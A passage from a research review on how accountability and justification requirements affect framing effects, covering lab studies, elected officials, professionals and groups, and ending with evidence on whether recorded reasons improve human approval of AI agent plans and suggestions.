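The group held accountable for accuracy did best, contrary to most of the laboratory research. When Chang and colleagues compared individual forecasters, the difference was smaller, about 0.018, and was significant on only one of their two measures of accuracy. The difference was almost zero on early questions but grew on later ones, presumably because people learned from their results.

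In a separate comparison, forecasters with no accountability scored 0.411, while those who answered for accuracy scored 0.282. This is weaker evidence that accountability helps. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to the control group, which also received no training or feedback. Training made little difference among forecasters who answered for accuracy, but feedback could explain much of the gap.

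The process group may have done worse because of how Chang and colleagues scored process. Half the score came from visible activity, including how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their justifications and how many news stories they opened. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. The activity measures were reasonable because such activity had correlated with accuracy in earlier years. But people trying to score well can update more often or add links without thinking any better. Process accountability might have done better under a different scoring system.

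Outcome accountability is not necessarily the way to reduce framing effects. Forecasters who were accountable for accuracy found out how well they had done about three times a month and could change their methods. But in the disease problem, both programmes save the same number of people on average, so results alone would never reveal that someone's choices depend on the wording.

Outcome accountability is more likely to reduce framing effects when one option is better and the wording sometimes leads people to choose the worse one. Even then, people would need to make many similar decisions, with clear and fairly quick results, before they could learn to ignore the wording. Someone who makes a few large decisions a year and waits years to see the consequences of each will not get that practice.

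The tournament also tested how persuasive people's written reasons were by letting other forecasters read them and then change their own forecasts. Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading reasons from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. These changes usually improved accuracy, by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons. The process group was more persuasive even though its own forecasts were less accurate, so a reviewer who relies on how convincing the written reasons are could easily favour the wrong decisions.

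## How audiences judge choices, and when justification strengthens a bias

The wording can sway reviewers too, leading them to favour the choice that fits it. If decision-makers expect this, having to answer to others could make a framing effect larger. There is good evidence that audiences approve of choices that fit the wording. There is much less evidence on whether people change their choices to win that approval, and most of it concerns biases other than framing.

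### Observers who read the same wording

In *Observers Penalize Decision Makers Whose Risk Preferences Are Unaffected by Loss-Gain Framing*, Dorison and Heller (2022) ran three preregistered experiments in which 1,954 US adults judged someone else's choice between a safe option and a risky one. Observers thought worse of a person who played safe when the description mentioned losses, and of a person who took the risk when it mentioned gains.

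The details below come from a 2020 poster by Dorison and Heller, *The reputational costs of ignoring decision frames*. The poster's samples add up to eight fewer people than the published total.

| Decision | Observers | What observers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes against influenza | 440 | Rated competence, warmth, confidence, leadership and morality | The preferred choice depended on the frame for all five ratings (each p < 0.001) |
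| A gamble for money | 444 | Decided how much money to give the decision-maker | The amount depended on whether the choice fitted the frame (p = 0.031) |
| A governor's response to COVID-19 | 1,062 | Rated the governor's leadership | Ratings differed by 0.76 standard deviations (p < 0.001) |

A difference of 0.76 standard deviations is large. If we drew one rating at random from each condition, the governor with the higher average rating would receive the higher of the two ratings about 70% of the time. The effect on money was weaker. A p-value of 0.031 with 444 people implies a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, assuming that each observer judged one choice under one wording.

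Observers' ratings of the governor followed the same pattern regardless of their education or their score on a reflection test. An organisation therefore can't count on removing the penalty by choosing clever or well-educated reviewers.

Dorison and Heller attribute the results to framing effects in the observers themselves. The wording leads observers to prefer one option, and they then judge anyone who chose the other more harshly. This is a problem for a health official who would choose the sure programme under either wording. People who read about lives saved will approve, but people who read about deaths will think the official a poor leader.

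Parkinson and Byrne (2017), in *Moral judgments of risky choices*, had already found something similar with the disease problem. They told people that a man called John had chosen one of the programmes, then either asked them to imagine that it had turned out well or badly (207 people) or told them that it had (173 people). People gave John more credit for a good outcome if he had made the choice that most people make under that wording, and blamed him more for a bad outcome if he had made the less common choice.

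The effects were modest. In the first experiment, they accounted for about 5% of the variation in praise and blame, and some groups had only 21 people. Participants had also rated how acceptable each programme was before they learned what John had chosen, which may have encouraged them to judge him by the opinion they had just given. But if the pattern is real, an official who ignores the wording can expect less credit for success and more blame for failure.

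### What a decision-maker could gain by following the wording

Suppose that, without an audience, a share p of people choose the sure programme in the lives-saved version and a share q choose it in the lives-lost version. The framing effect is g = p − q. Now suppose that everyone must justify their choice to an audience that has read the same description, and that a fraction c of those whose choice would have displeased the audience switch to the other programme. The share choosing the sure programme rises to p + c(1 − p) in the lives-saved version and falls to q − cq in the lives-lost version, so the framing effect becomes g + c(1 − g).

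In the meta-analysis that Kühberger cites, p was 63% and q was 41%, so the framing effect, g, was 22 points. It would grow to about 30 points if a tenth of the people whose choices would have displeased the audience switched, and to about 42 if a quarter did.

Nobody has measured c. Dorison and Heller studied the people who judge, and did not test whether decision-makers anticipate the penalty or change their choices to avoid it. Dorison (2023) makes the same distinction in *Reputational Rationality Theory*, which is a theory of how observers evaluate people rather than of how people respond to being observed. Dorison and Heller also note that the vast majority of laboratory framing studies do not involve reputation. A wish for approval is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the usual framing effect, though it could add to it.

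Research on failing projects gives the best reason to doubt that c is large. In *Staying the Course* (2021), Dorison, Umphres and Lerner described a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Observers could send part of a cash bonus to someone who had supposedly decided what the executive should do. They sent 60% of it to people who chose to finish the inferior product, which most economists would call a mistake, and 47% to people who chose to abandon it.

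In a further experiment, 1,589 people made the decision themselves. Some learned that an observer would see their choice and could consider it when sending them money, while the others knew their choice would stay private. Being observed made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.32). If half of people would finish the product in private, the top of that interval corresponds to about 57% in public, so a large effect of being observed is unlikely, at least in this task.

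Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have already internalized what others would think, so they choose the same way with or without an audience. If the same is true of framing, a real audience would have little additional effect. However, nobody in this experiment had to give reasons, and people who must defend a choice may think harder about which option others will approve of.

If people do follow the wording to please others, they may be acting sensibly. Dorison (2022), in *A reputational perspective on rational framing effects*, argues that we can't call a choice irrational without considering the person's goals, which often include making a good impression. In the disease problem, both options save the same number of lives on average, so pleasing the audience loses none on average. In most real decisions one option is better, and an official who picks the worse one to please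 the audience gets the approval while other people are harmed.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Apart from a few hints, such as LeBoeuf and Shafir's surgery problem, the direct evidence that justification can strengthen a bias comes from research on biases other than framing. The best-known example is the decoy effect, which Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, calls the attraction effect. He gave 372 students a series of choices between products. Some students answered anonymously, while the others had to put their names on the questionnaire and were told that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask them for justifications.

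One choice was between a $1.90 six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 six-pack rated 75. Simonson then added a decoy, a third six-pack that was clearly worse than one of them. A $3.10 six-pack rated 75 costs more than the $2.80 one for the same quality, so it makes the $2.80 one look good. A $2.20 six-pack rated 65 does the same for the $1.90 one. Neither decoy is a reason to change one's mind about the original two.

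| Share choosing the $2.80 beer | Anonymous | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy worse than the $2.80 beer | 67% | 87% |
| Decoy worse than the $1.90 beer | 57% | 53% |
| Decoy effect | 10 points | 34 points |

Averaged over the beer choice and a similar choice between cars, the decoy effect was about 17 points larger among accountable students. Simonson's statistical model adjusted for how much each student cared about features such as price. In that model, being better than the decoy multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 3.2 for anonymous students and 5.0 for accountable ones (p < 0.05 for the difference). A pilot study with 147 students also found a larger effect under accountability.

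This result doesn't fit well with Tetlock's social contingency model. The students knew before choosing that they would be held accountable, and most could not have known their classmates' taste in beer, so the model predicts more self-critical thinking. Simonson argues that people who don't know their audience's views use whatever information they have to guess how the audience will react. How to weigh quality against price is a matter of taste, but nobody can dispute that $2.80 is less than $3.10 for the same quality. "200 people will be saved for certain" is similarly hard to dispute, which may be why it appeals to someone who expects to have to justify the choice.

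More thought does not necessarily help, either. Simonson asked another group to think aloud while choosing. One student, who had rated distance 10 out of 10 in importance and variety 4, at first chose the nearest of three supermarkets. The student then switched to one of the two more distant shops after noticing that it was both closer and better stocked than the other, which was the decoy. In general, people who chose the option that beat the decoy, and who had not started from a favourite feature, talked for longer and were more likely to mention both advantages and disadvantages.

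Simonson predicted that accountability would also strengthen the compromise effect, the tendency to prefer a middle option. For example, 48% of students chose a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% risk of needing repair when it was the middle option of three, but only 26% did when it was at one end. Accountability increased this effect in the pilot study, but in the main study the average increase was only 2.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Simonson points out that the threat of evaluation was less convincing at two of the three universities, and the increase was significant at his own university. But he made that comparison after seeing the overall result, so the evidence that accountability strengthens the compromise effect is mixed.

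He also asked 100 students to predict how a class would react to each choice. They expected the option that beat the decoy to attract less criticism and be easier to justify. They expected a middle option to attract less criticism too, but thought it no easier to justify. Asking people for written reasons may therefore encourage different choices than putting them in front of an audience, because written reasons need to be easy to state, while people facing an audience may prefer whatever is least likely to draw questions.

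### Justifying a choice to oneself

Connolly and colleagues asked whether it matters who must find the reasons convincing. In their larger experiment, 242 business students chose either a job for themselves or a plant manager for a company. One candidate for manager had an interview rating of 7 and a work-sample score of 66, and the other had 5 and 80. A third candidate was a decoy, such as one with an interview rating of 7 and a work-sample score of 54.

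Some students expected a graduate student to evaluate an essay about their decision and knew they might also be interviewed. Others read a reminder that they might later regret their choice. A control group was told neither. The decoy was meant to make one main option look better for half of the students and the other look better for the rest, so about 50% would choose the favored option if decoys had no effect.

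| | Chose the option that beat the decoy |
|---|---|
| Control | 68% |
| Accountable to others | 76% |
| Reminded of regret | 41% |

The 8-point increase under accountability could be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −6 to 22 points). All of it came from the choice of a manager, where the figure rose from 66% to 83%. In the choice of a job it stayed at about 70%. This experiment is therefore only weak evidence that accountability strengthens the decoy effect.

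The reminder of regret made a much clearer difference, and it had also reduced the decoy effect in a smaller experiment with 62 students. Students who read it were more concerned with justifying the choice to themselves. Connolly and colleagues suggest that "at least it beats the decoy" is a good enough reason to give other people, but that people reject it when they examine their own reasons honestly.

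The essays fit this explanation. Accountable students wrote more than the others, but longer explanations did not indicate less biased choices. Among accountable students, 38% pointed out that the decoy was worse than one of the options, compared with 15% of the control group. Across the whole experiment, 52 of the 53 people who pointed this out had chosen the option that beat the decoy. They wrote the essays after choosing, so some may have thought of the argument only then.

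These experiments did not test whether a reminder of regret reduces framing effects, and it could easily strengthen them. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved may imagine regretting a gamble that loses them, while someone who reads that 400 people will die may imagine regretting having given up on them. Thinking about regret could then push people toward the choice that the wording favors.

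### Reading too much into irrelevant facts

Accountability can also strengthen a bias when people have no obvious favourite to defend. For example, Tetlock and Boettger studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken a judgment, by asking students to predict the grades of a student named Robert. The average grade was 3.0.

| Average distance of the prediction from 3.0 | Anonymous | Accountable |
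|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours plus irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The irrelevant facts reduced the distance by about 0.26 for anonymous students and 0.51 for accountable students. A second task, about whether a therapy patient was likely to have abused a child, produced the same pattern.

With study hours alone, accountable students made predictions as extreme as anyone else's. When they received more relevant facts pointing the same way, their predictions were more extreme than those of anonymous students (0.78 from the average, compared with 0.67), so they were not just being cautious. But some found far-fetched meanings in the irrelevant facts, even though all of them were allowed to ignore the information and predict a grade of 3.0. One decided that Robert must be emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Another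 took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial.

People who must justify a decision might also treat the wording of a choice as a sign of the writer's opinion. An official who expects questions could reason that the experts wrote "will be saved" because they are confident in the sure programme, or "will die" because they consider it unacceptable. Sometimes that inference would be right, since people do choose words to convey an opinion. But if the writer chose the wording arbitrarily or to persuade, thinking harder about it would only increase its influence.

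### Reasons as an excuse

People in these experiments were apparently trying to choose well, or at least to look as if they had. A chance to give reasons may also make it easier to choose selfishly. *The Joint Effect of Justification and Uncertainty on Real Earnings Management* describes an experiment in which students, acting as managers, decided whether to keep or drop a project, with payoffs in an experimental currency.

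| | Manager receives | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the project | 150 | 450 |
| Keep it, good outcome (75% chance) | 120 | 520 |
| Keep it, bad outcome (25% chance) | 80 | 400 |

Keeping the project gives the manager an average of 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110 and the owners an average of 490. So on average, a manager who drops it gains 40 and the owners lose 40. Some managers knew the 75% figure, while others saw only a picture of a jar of coloured chips and had to estimate the odds. In half of the conditions, managers were asked to explain their decision to the owners.

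| Dropped the project | No explanation | Explanation to owners |
|---|---|---|
| Manager knew the odds | 38% | 25% |
| Manager did not know the odds | 32% | 58% |

When the odds were unknown, managers who could explain themselves were more likely to take the selfish option. Of the 11 who took it, 7 told the owners about the danger of a bad outcome, and some managers who gave such reasons later admitted to the researchers that they had wanted the higher payoff. *The Joint Effect of Justification and Uncertainty on Real Earnings Management* attributes this to moral licensing, in which people feel entitled to act selfishly after doing something that seems good. In this case, the managers had been open with the owners.

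The evidence is thin. The main analysis included only 104 people, and the effect of explanation in the unknown-odds condition was not significant by itself (p = 0.080). The difference between the two effects of explanation was just significant (p = 0.046), but it is not significant if we include the 31 people who made mistakes on a quiz about the payoffs (p = 0.216).

The idea still matters for framing because the wording of a problem can supply the excuse. Suppose an official wants to gamble for personal reasons, perhaps because a big success would help their career. "We could not just let 400 people die" is a respectable explanation if the official read the lives-lost version, but it sounds odd if they read only that 200 will be saved. If the official gambles only when a good excuse is available, having to explain the choice makes it depend more on the wording. No experiment appears to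 have tested this.

### What has the audience read?

This suggests that it matters which description the audience has seen. Officials often pass on the same briefing they read, so the minister starts from the same wording. But someone else could give the minister the other version, or both. The table shows what would probably happen if decision-makers cared about approval and knew what their audience had read.

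| Audience read | Choice most likely to win approval | Predicted framing effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wording | The one the wording favours | Larger, or unchanged if people don't adapt | Observers' approval tested; effect on choosers untested |
| The other wording | The one the chooser's own wording makes less attractive | Smaller, or even reversed | Effect on choosers untested |
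| Both wordings | One with reasons that make sense under both | Smaller | Observers' approval and effect on choosers untested |

If the audience has read the other wording, switching to please it lowers the framing effect instead of raising it, and the effect becomes g − c(1 + g). If g is 22 points and 10% of those who would displease the audience switch, the effect falls to about 10 points. If 18% switch, it disappears, and if more than that switch, it reverses. This could happen without anyone understanding that the descriptions are equivalent, because people would only be switching to the option favored by the audience's wording.

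An official who hears that the minister has read about 400 deaths might also learn something, though, because the official now has both descriptions and can work out that the sure programme is the same in each. An official who isn't told will probably assume that the minister read the same briefing, and any correction will come only when the minister objects.

Reviewers who have read both versions seem the most promising audience, because they can ask about the 400 deaths whichever version the official saw. But reading both does not make them neutral. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's second study, most people who answered both versions of the disease problem kept the choice they had made under the first. Reviewers may do the same, and then approve of whichever choice fits the version they read first. Having half of the reviewers read each version first would at least stop them all from leaning the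 same way.

A study could test whether approval affects choices with relatively few participants by comparing an audience that has read the same wording as the person choosing with one that has read the other wording. The two predicted framing effects differ by 2c, where c is the share of people who switch among those whose choice would displease their audience. If one in ten switch, the difference is 20 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 784 people in total. Comparing the same-wording audience with no audience takes more than 1,200 people per cell, because the predicted increase is only about 8 points.

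## Studies of politicians, professionals and decision groups

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or survey volunteers with nothing at stake after the session. Politicians, managers and hospital leaders answer for decisions as part of their jobs. They may have learned to ignore how a choice is worded, or to follow the wording because voters and colleagues do. Experiments on such people have found the usual framing effects, so experience does not seem to remove them. Very few of these experiments also varied accountability.

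### Local politicians in the United States

Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified disease problem to 440 serving local politicians from across the United States. The politicians' choices depended strongly on whether the problem mentioned gains or losses. Some politicians also read a reminder that the decision was public and could affect their chances at the next election. The reminder made them take significantly more risk, but only if they intended to run again.

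The increase in risk-taking is surprising because Tetlock and Mellers list greater risk aversion among the usual effects of accountability. But an overall increase need not change the framing effect.

A politician who followed the wording to please voters would instead take fewer risks after reading about lives saved and more after reading about deaths. Dorison and Heller's observers rewarded those choices. The overall rise in risk-taking does not show whether any politicians responded this way, because more risk-taking in the loss version alone would also raise the average.

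The experiment was also too small to show much about the framing effect. With 440 people in four equal cells, the smallest change in the effect that it could reliably detect is about 2.8/√110 = 0.27, or 27 percentage points, which is larger than an average framing effect. The politicians who wanted re-election were an even smaller group.

Experimenters also cannot randomly assign politicians to want re-election. Politicians who plan to run again may differ from those who don't in age, confidence or attitude to risk, and any of these could explain why only they responded to the reminder. *Online Appendix for "Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior"* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2019) reports that national legislators who overestimated their chances of re-election were more likely to choose the gamble in the disease problem.

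### Legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) compared members of parliament in three countries with the general public. One of their experiments comes close to testing whether having to justify a decision reduces framing effects, because it varied both the wording of the disease problem and the level of accountability.

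In the high-accountability version, the legislator's own country was planning for the outbreak, the two programmes were coming up for a vote in the Health Committee, and the legislator was a member of that committee. The low-accountability version asked people to imagine that Germany was planning for the outbreak, and gave them no role. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give these estimates of how many people chose the gamble:

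| | People | Lives saved | Lives lost | Low accountability | High accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 154 | 41% | 80% | 60% | 54% |
| General public | 1,557 | 36% | 71% | 54% | 53% |

Legislators were at least as susceptible to framing as the public, with an effect of 39 points compared with 35. Accountability did not significantly change how often either group gambled. The 95% confidence interval for the change among legislators runs from about −22 to +9 points, so these results do not clearly contradict the rise in risk-taking found among American local politicians.

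The published regressions do not test whether accountability changed the framing effect. For the legislators, the omission hardly matters, because with about 38 people per cell the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 40 points, roughly the size of the whole framing effect.

The public sample is much more useful because it had about 390 people per cell, enough to detect a change of 13 or 14 points, about the size of the change DeKay's complete descriptions produced. The experiment is therefore one of the largest to cross framing with any form of accountability. Sheffer and colleagues have released their data, so someone could easily run the missing test.

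Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because the high-accountability version reminded participants of a public role but did not mention anyone asking for their reasons. It also replaced Germans with the participants' compatriots. A Canadian legislator might treat a risk to Canadians differently from a risk to Germans without thinking about accountability.

A second round of interviews used a more realistic kind of pressure. In this scenario, a government loan programme had returned less than expected, and officials wanted another $100 million to extend it for a year. In the high-accountability version, the election was a month away and reporters were asking how the legislator would vote. Of the 382 legislators in this experiment, 81% of those given this version supported the extension, compared with 86% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

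Sheffer and colleagues interpret the high support as escalating commitment to a failing project. But the officials in the scenario predicted that the extension would recover both its own cost and the earlier shortfall, so a legislator who trusted them had a good reason to vote for it. The study also didn't include a second, equivalent description of the scenario.

Sheffer (2019), in *Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias*, studied an effect closer to framing. He asked 377 legislators in the same three countries to choose between economic policy plans, and varied which plan he presented as the status quo. When the task implied more accountability, female legislators favoured the status quo more strongly, while male legislators became more likely to abandon it. The general public did not show this pattern.

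In this round, accountability did change how the "status quo" label affected legislators' choices, but in opposite directions for women and men. An analysis of all legislators together could have missed both changes. Only about a third of the legislators, roughly 125, were women, so the result needs a larger replication. The label also conveys relevant information, since changing a policy has real drawbacks.

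### Professionals deciding for clients and colleagues

Professionals often decide on behalf of other people, which some psychologists expect to make them calmer and more analytical. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people in Norway.

Participants in the first three experiments read a version of the disease problem adapted to their work, and those in the fourth read a more general problem about salary negotiations. About half imagined deciding for themselves and the rest for someone else (a client in the advisers' experiment, a colleague in the others). Everyone saw both wordings in random order and rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the safe option) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one).

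| Participants | People | Decision | Average rating, gains | Average rating, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers at a trade union | 271 | Pension investment | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| Local government staff, mostly leaders | 237 | Layoffs | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| Hospital staff, mostly leaders | 239 | Layoffs | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| Employees and leaders in various organisations | 590 | Salary negotiation | 3.28 | 3.61 |

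The framing effect was significant in all four experiments but small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation each time. The effect may have been small partly because everyone saw both wordings.

Deciding for someone else did not significantly change the framing effect in any of the experiments. The financial advisers came closest (p = 0.077), but deciding for a client appeared to increase the effect. The published correlations imply a gap between the wordings of about 0.1 points when they decided for themselves and 0.6 points when they decided for a client. The advisers were more cautious with a client's gains, as Pahlke and colleagues' participants in Munich were with gains they shared with a stranger.

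Each experiment was too small to reliably detect even the complete disappearance of its framing effect. A rough calculation that combines them suggests the framing effect was about 0.13 points larger for people deciding for others (95% confidence interval about −0.07 to 0.32). The average effect was about 0.34 points, so deciding for others is unlikely to have reduced it by more than about a fifth.

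This is better evidence than Mayiwar's Bayesian tests, which favour no interaction by factors of 25 to 97. In the first three experiments, the same method also slightly favours no framing effect, even though that effect was statistically significant. The method therefore seems heavily biased towards finding no effect.

The advisers also reported relying less on intuition when they decided for a client (5.01 on a nine-point scale, versus 5.74 for themselves). If framing effects came mainly from intuition, the effect should have been smaller when they decided for a client. Self-reports are an imperfect measure of how people think, but this result does not support the idea that a more detached decision-maker is less susceptible to wording.

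None of these people expected the client or colleague to question them, so the experiments test the effect of being responsible for others, not the effect of having to justify a decision.

### Answering to one's own profession

Professionals usually know a lot about the people they answer to, which in Tetlock's model encourages them to adopt whatever view those people will accept. The study of advertising agencies in *Do the Right Thing* shows how this can lead colleagues in the same firm to adopt different views.

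Staff first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements. They then received consumer research and predicted how much consumers would like each advertisement. Only some expected to answer for their predictions, and some received more informative research than others.

Accountable staff in the research and account departments gave the research more weight than their colleagues who were not accountable, while accountable staff in the creative department gave it less. Each group moved towards the style of its own supervisors, who valued numbers in the research and account departments and personal judgment in the creative department. *Do the Right Thing* calls this "policy bolstering" and warns that it can make agreement harder in a mixed group.

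One benefit of accountability was that people relied more on their own judgment when the research was uninformative, which suggests that they had examined the data closely. But accountability also made them more confident in their predictions, whether or not they were accurate.

The experiment did not vary the wording of a choice, so it supports only a tentative prediction about framing. If accountable professionals lean towards arguments their profession respects, requiring them to justify decisions could have different effects in different departments. An analyst who answers to other analysts might calculate that saving 200 people means losing 400. Someone whose superiors value instinct might trust their first reaction to "saved" or "die" more than they did before the requirement. A trial in one department would then poorly predict the effects in the rest of the organisation.

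No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by giving auditors, doctors or public managers one of two equivalent descriptions and telling half of them to expect questions about their decision. Recruitment is one obstacle, because detecting a 14-point change in the framing effect takes about 1,600 people. Israel's parliament has 120 members, and Canada's House of Commons had 308 when Sheffer and colleagues conducted their interviews. Local officials and hospital staff would be more practical to study because there are many more of them.

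### Groups whose members must convince one another

Committees make many professional decisions, and their members usually have to give one another reasons before deciding. This resembles the early accountability that theorists consider most useful. But the members have often all read the same briefing, so none of them starts from the alternative framing.

*From individual preference construction to group decisions* (Milch, Weber and colleagues, 2009) reviews two earlier experiments with conflicting results. In both, people answered framing problems alone and then in groups. Neale and colleagues (1986) found a smaller framing effect in groups. But when Paese and colleagues (1993) used a version of the disease problem with the same wording at both stages, the effect was larger in groups, at least for the gain wording.

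Deciding in a group might or might not reduce framing effects. Only one member needs to point out that saving 200 people leaves 400 to die, because the others can check this at once. If each person had a 20% chance of pointing it out, the chance that someone in a group of three would do so is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. However, people who have read the same words are likely to overlook the same things. Milch and colleagues also cite research showing that members often fail to share information that only they have, and that groups can be as prone as individuals to other biases, such as anchoring.

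Milch and colleagues recruited 102 people in 34 groups of three. The groups already existed as student clubs or teams of colleagues, unlike most groups in such studies. Participants read that a virus threatened 600 students and chose between a sure programme and a gamble, described in terms of students protected or infected. In 18 groups, the members first decided alone, while the other 16 groups first saw the problem together.

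| Share choosing the gamble | Students protected | Students infected | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Groups whose members had already decided | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Groups new to the problem | 60% | 83% | 23 points |

Milch and colleagues expected discussion to reduce the framing effect, especially in groups that were new to the problem, but neither difference was significant. Among all 34 groups, the framing effect was about 26 points, almost as large as among individuals, but it was not significant on its own (95% confidence interval about −4 to 56 points). The experiment had too few groups to show whether discussion reduces the framing effect, so the nonsignificant result is not evidence that discussion removed it.

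Everyone in this experiment also wrote down reasons after choosing, alone or as a group. The framing effect among individuals was still 30 points, but this experiment, too, lacked a comparison group of people who gave no reasons.

In their written reasons, individuals mentioned helping or saving an average of 1.13 times when the problem was about protection and 0.57 times when it was about infection. For groups, the averages were 0.78 and 0.63, a difference that could be due to chance, though groups still wrote more about illness and death when the problem mentioned infection. Discussion partly removed the wording's influence on the reasons, but choices still differed by about 26 points between the two wordings. A reviewer therefore can't assume that the wording had no effect on a decision just because the written justification sounds neutral.

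Of the topics that groups mentioned in their reasons, certainty was the most closely related to their choices. Of the 22 groups that did not mention it, 20 chose the gamble, compared with 3 of the 12 that did. Groups may have come up with these reasons after deciding, but spoken arguments for the sure option, recorded before each group decided, also predicted the choice. Milch and colleagues conclude that the arguments drove the decisions, which is possible, but people who already prefer the sure option will also argue for it.

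The same groups also decided when to receive prize money. Some chose between $65 that day and a larger sum in three months, while others chose between $75 in three months and a smaller sum that day. The two versions are similar but not equivalent, so this is framing only in a loose sense.

Milch and colleagues measured patience with a discount factor, where 1 means that waiting a year does not reduce the value of money and lower numbers mean more impatience. Individuals averaged 0.54 when the question was about delaying the money and 0.64 when it was about receiving it sooner, a difference that was not significant. Groups that were new to the decision averaged 0.94 for delaying the money and 0.57 for receiving it sooner. Discussion seems to have created a large difference between the versions, in the opposite direction to the one earlier studies had found in individuals. This result comes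 from only about 15 groups, but it suggests that discussion can change the influence of wording without reducing it.

Milch and colleagues suggest that committees may sometimes do better if members do not form opinions in advance. That advice is based mainly on the prize decision, because preparation made no clear difference in the virus problem.

Changing what group members read may be more useful than telling them not to prepare. Paese and colleagues also had some people decide alone under one wording and then discuss the problem in groups under the other, and these groups showed a smaller framing effect. After seeing both wordings, some members may have realised that they described the same options. But the effect could also have shrunk because the first wording was still influencing members in the opposite direction.

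## Requiring recorded reasons for accepting an AI plan

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing files or making purchases, and they often stop to ask a person for approval. An organisation could require this approver to record a reason for accepting a plan. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this makes approval depend less on the plan's wording. The nearest evidence comes from one experiment on choosing between AI systems, another on accepting AI suggestions, and several studies of how people supervise agents.

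### Choosing between AI systems

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) varied both framing and accountability in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*. They asked 468 people to imagine choosing an AI system for an organisation. The more accurate systems were less transparent, meaning people could understand less of how they worked.

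| System | Accuracy wording | Error wording | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% accuracy rate | 25% error rate | Full |
| B | 85% accuracy rate | 15% error rate | Partial |
| C | 95% accuracy rate | 5% error rate | None |

Each participant saw one wording and chose a system for one of four purposes: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring credit or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. About half read that they alone were responsible for the choice and had to be able to justify it afterwards. The others read that their choice would only inform a final decision and that they would not have to justify it.

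Hunsicker and colleagues expected the error wording to lead more people to choose the more accurate systems. The difference was in that direction but not significant (p = 0.226), and it was small, equivalent to about 5 percentage points in a choice that would otherwise split evenly. The wording did affect trust. People who read about accuracy trusted their chosen system more than those who read about errors, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and thought it more competent.

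The choice may have stayed the same because participants saw all three systems side by side, and system C beats system A by 20 percentage points under either wording. Someone deciding whether to accept a single recommendation has no such comparison, and the wording seems to matter more in that case. Hunsicker and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Song (2020), in which people moved further towards an AI system's suggestions when they read that it was 80% accurate than when they read that it made errors 20% of the time. People who read nothing about its accuracy followed its suggestions most.

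In the full sample, accountability made people more likely to prefer accuracy (odds ratio 1.45, p = 0.030). But 106 people failed a question at the end about whether the instructions had asked them to feel accountable. When Hunsicker and colleagues excluded them, the effect was no longer significant, so the researchers declined to interpret it. Of those 106, 21 had also failed another check, so up to 85 of the 468 people in the analysis had missed or forgotten the instruction, and others may have guessed correctly. Excluding people who failed doesn't fully solve the problem, because one version of the instructions may have been easier to remember than the other.

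The main regression tests framing and accountability separately, so even a reliable effect would not have shown that accountability reduces framing effects. With about 117 people in each combination of framing and accountability, the experiment could reliably detect a change in the framing effect only if it was about 26 points or more, roughly five times the size of the effect it found. The accountability instruction combined sole responsibility with a possible need to justify the choice, and nobody had to give a reason before choosing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about accountability, and even weaker evidence about recorded reasons.

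### Writing reasons for accepting AI suggestions

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) directly tested the effect of requiring written reasons, but did not vary the wording. Students on a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from an AI model for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical interpretation of results and an unsuitable structure. Some students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while others also had to write briefly why.

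| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision and reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who wrote reasons accepted about one fewer of the four flawed suggestions and at least as many of the sound ones, so they did not simply become stricter about every suggestion. This is good evidence that requiring reasons can improve decisions about AI output, at least when half of that output is faulty.

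The students' reasons were often poor. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Some repeated the benefits described in the AI model's suggestion. Of the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem. More objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, which would have been a bad reason to reject a sound counterargument. An organisation can't judge whether the requirement works just by reading the records, because people may write a weak reason for a good decision.

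Tao and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad.

The result does not easily extend to framing. A student who thinks about an invented theory can find a mistake in it, as with the questions on a reflection test, but a plan described as restoring 200 accounts may contain no mistake to find. The students who repeated the AI model's own arguments are a closer parallel, because an approver who repeats a plan's arguments will also repeat its wording.

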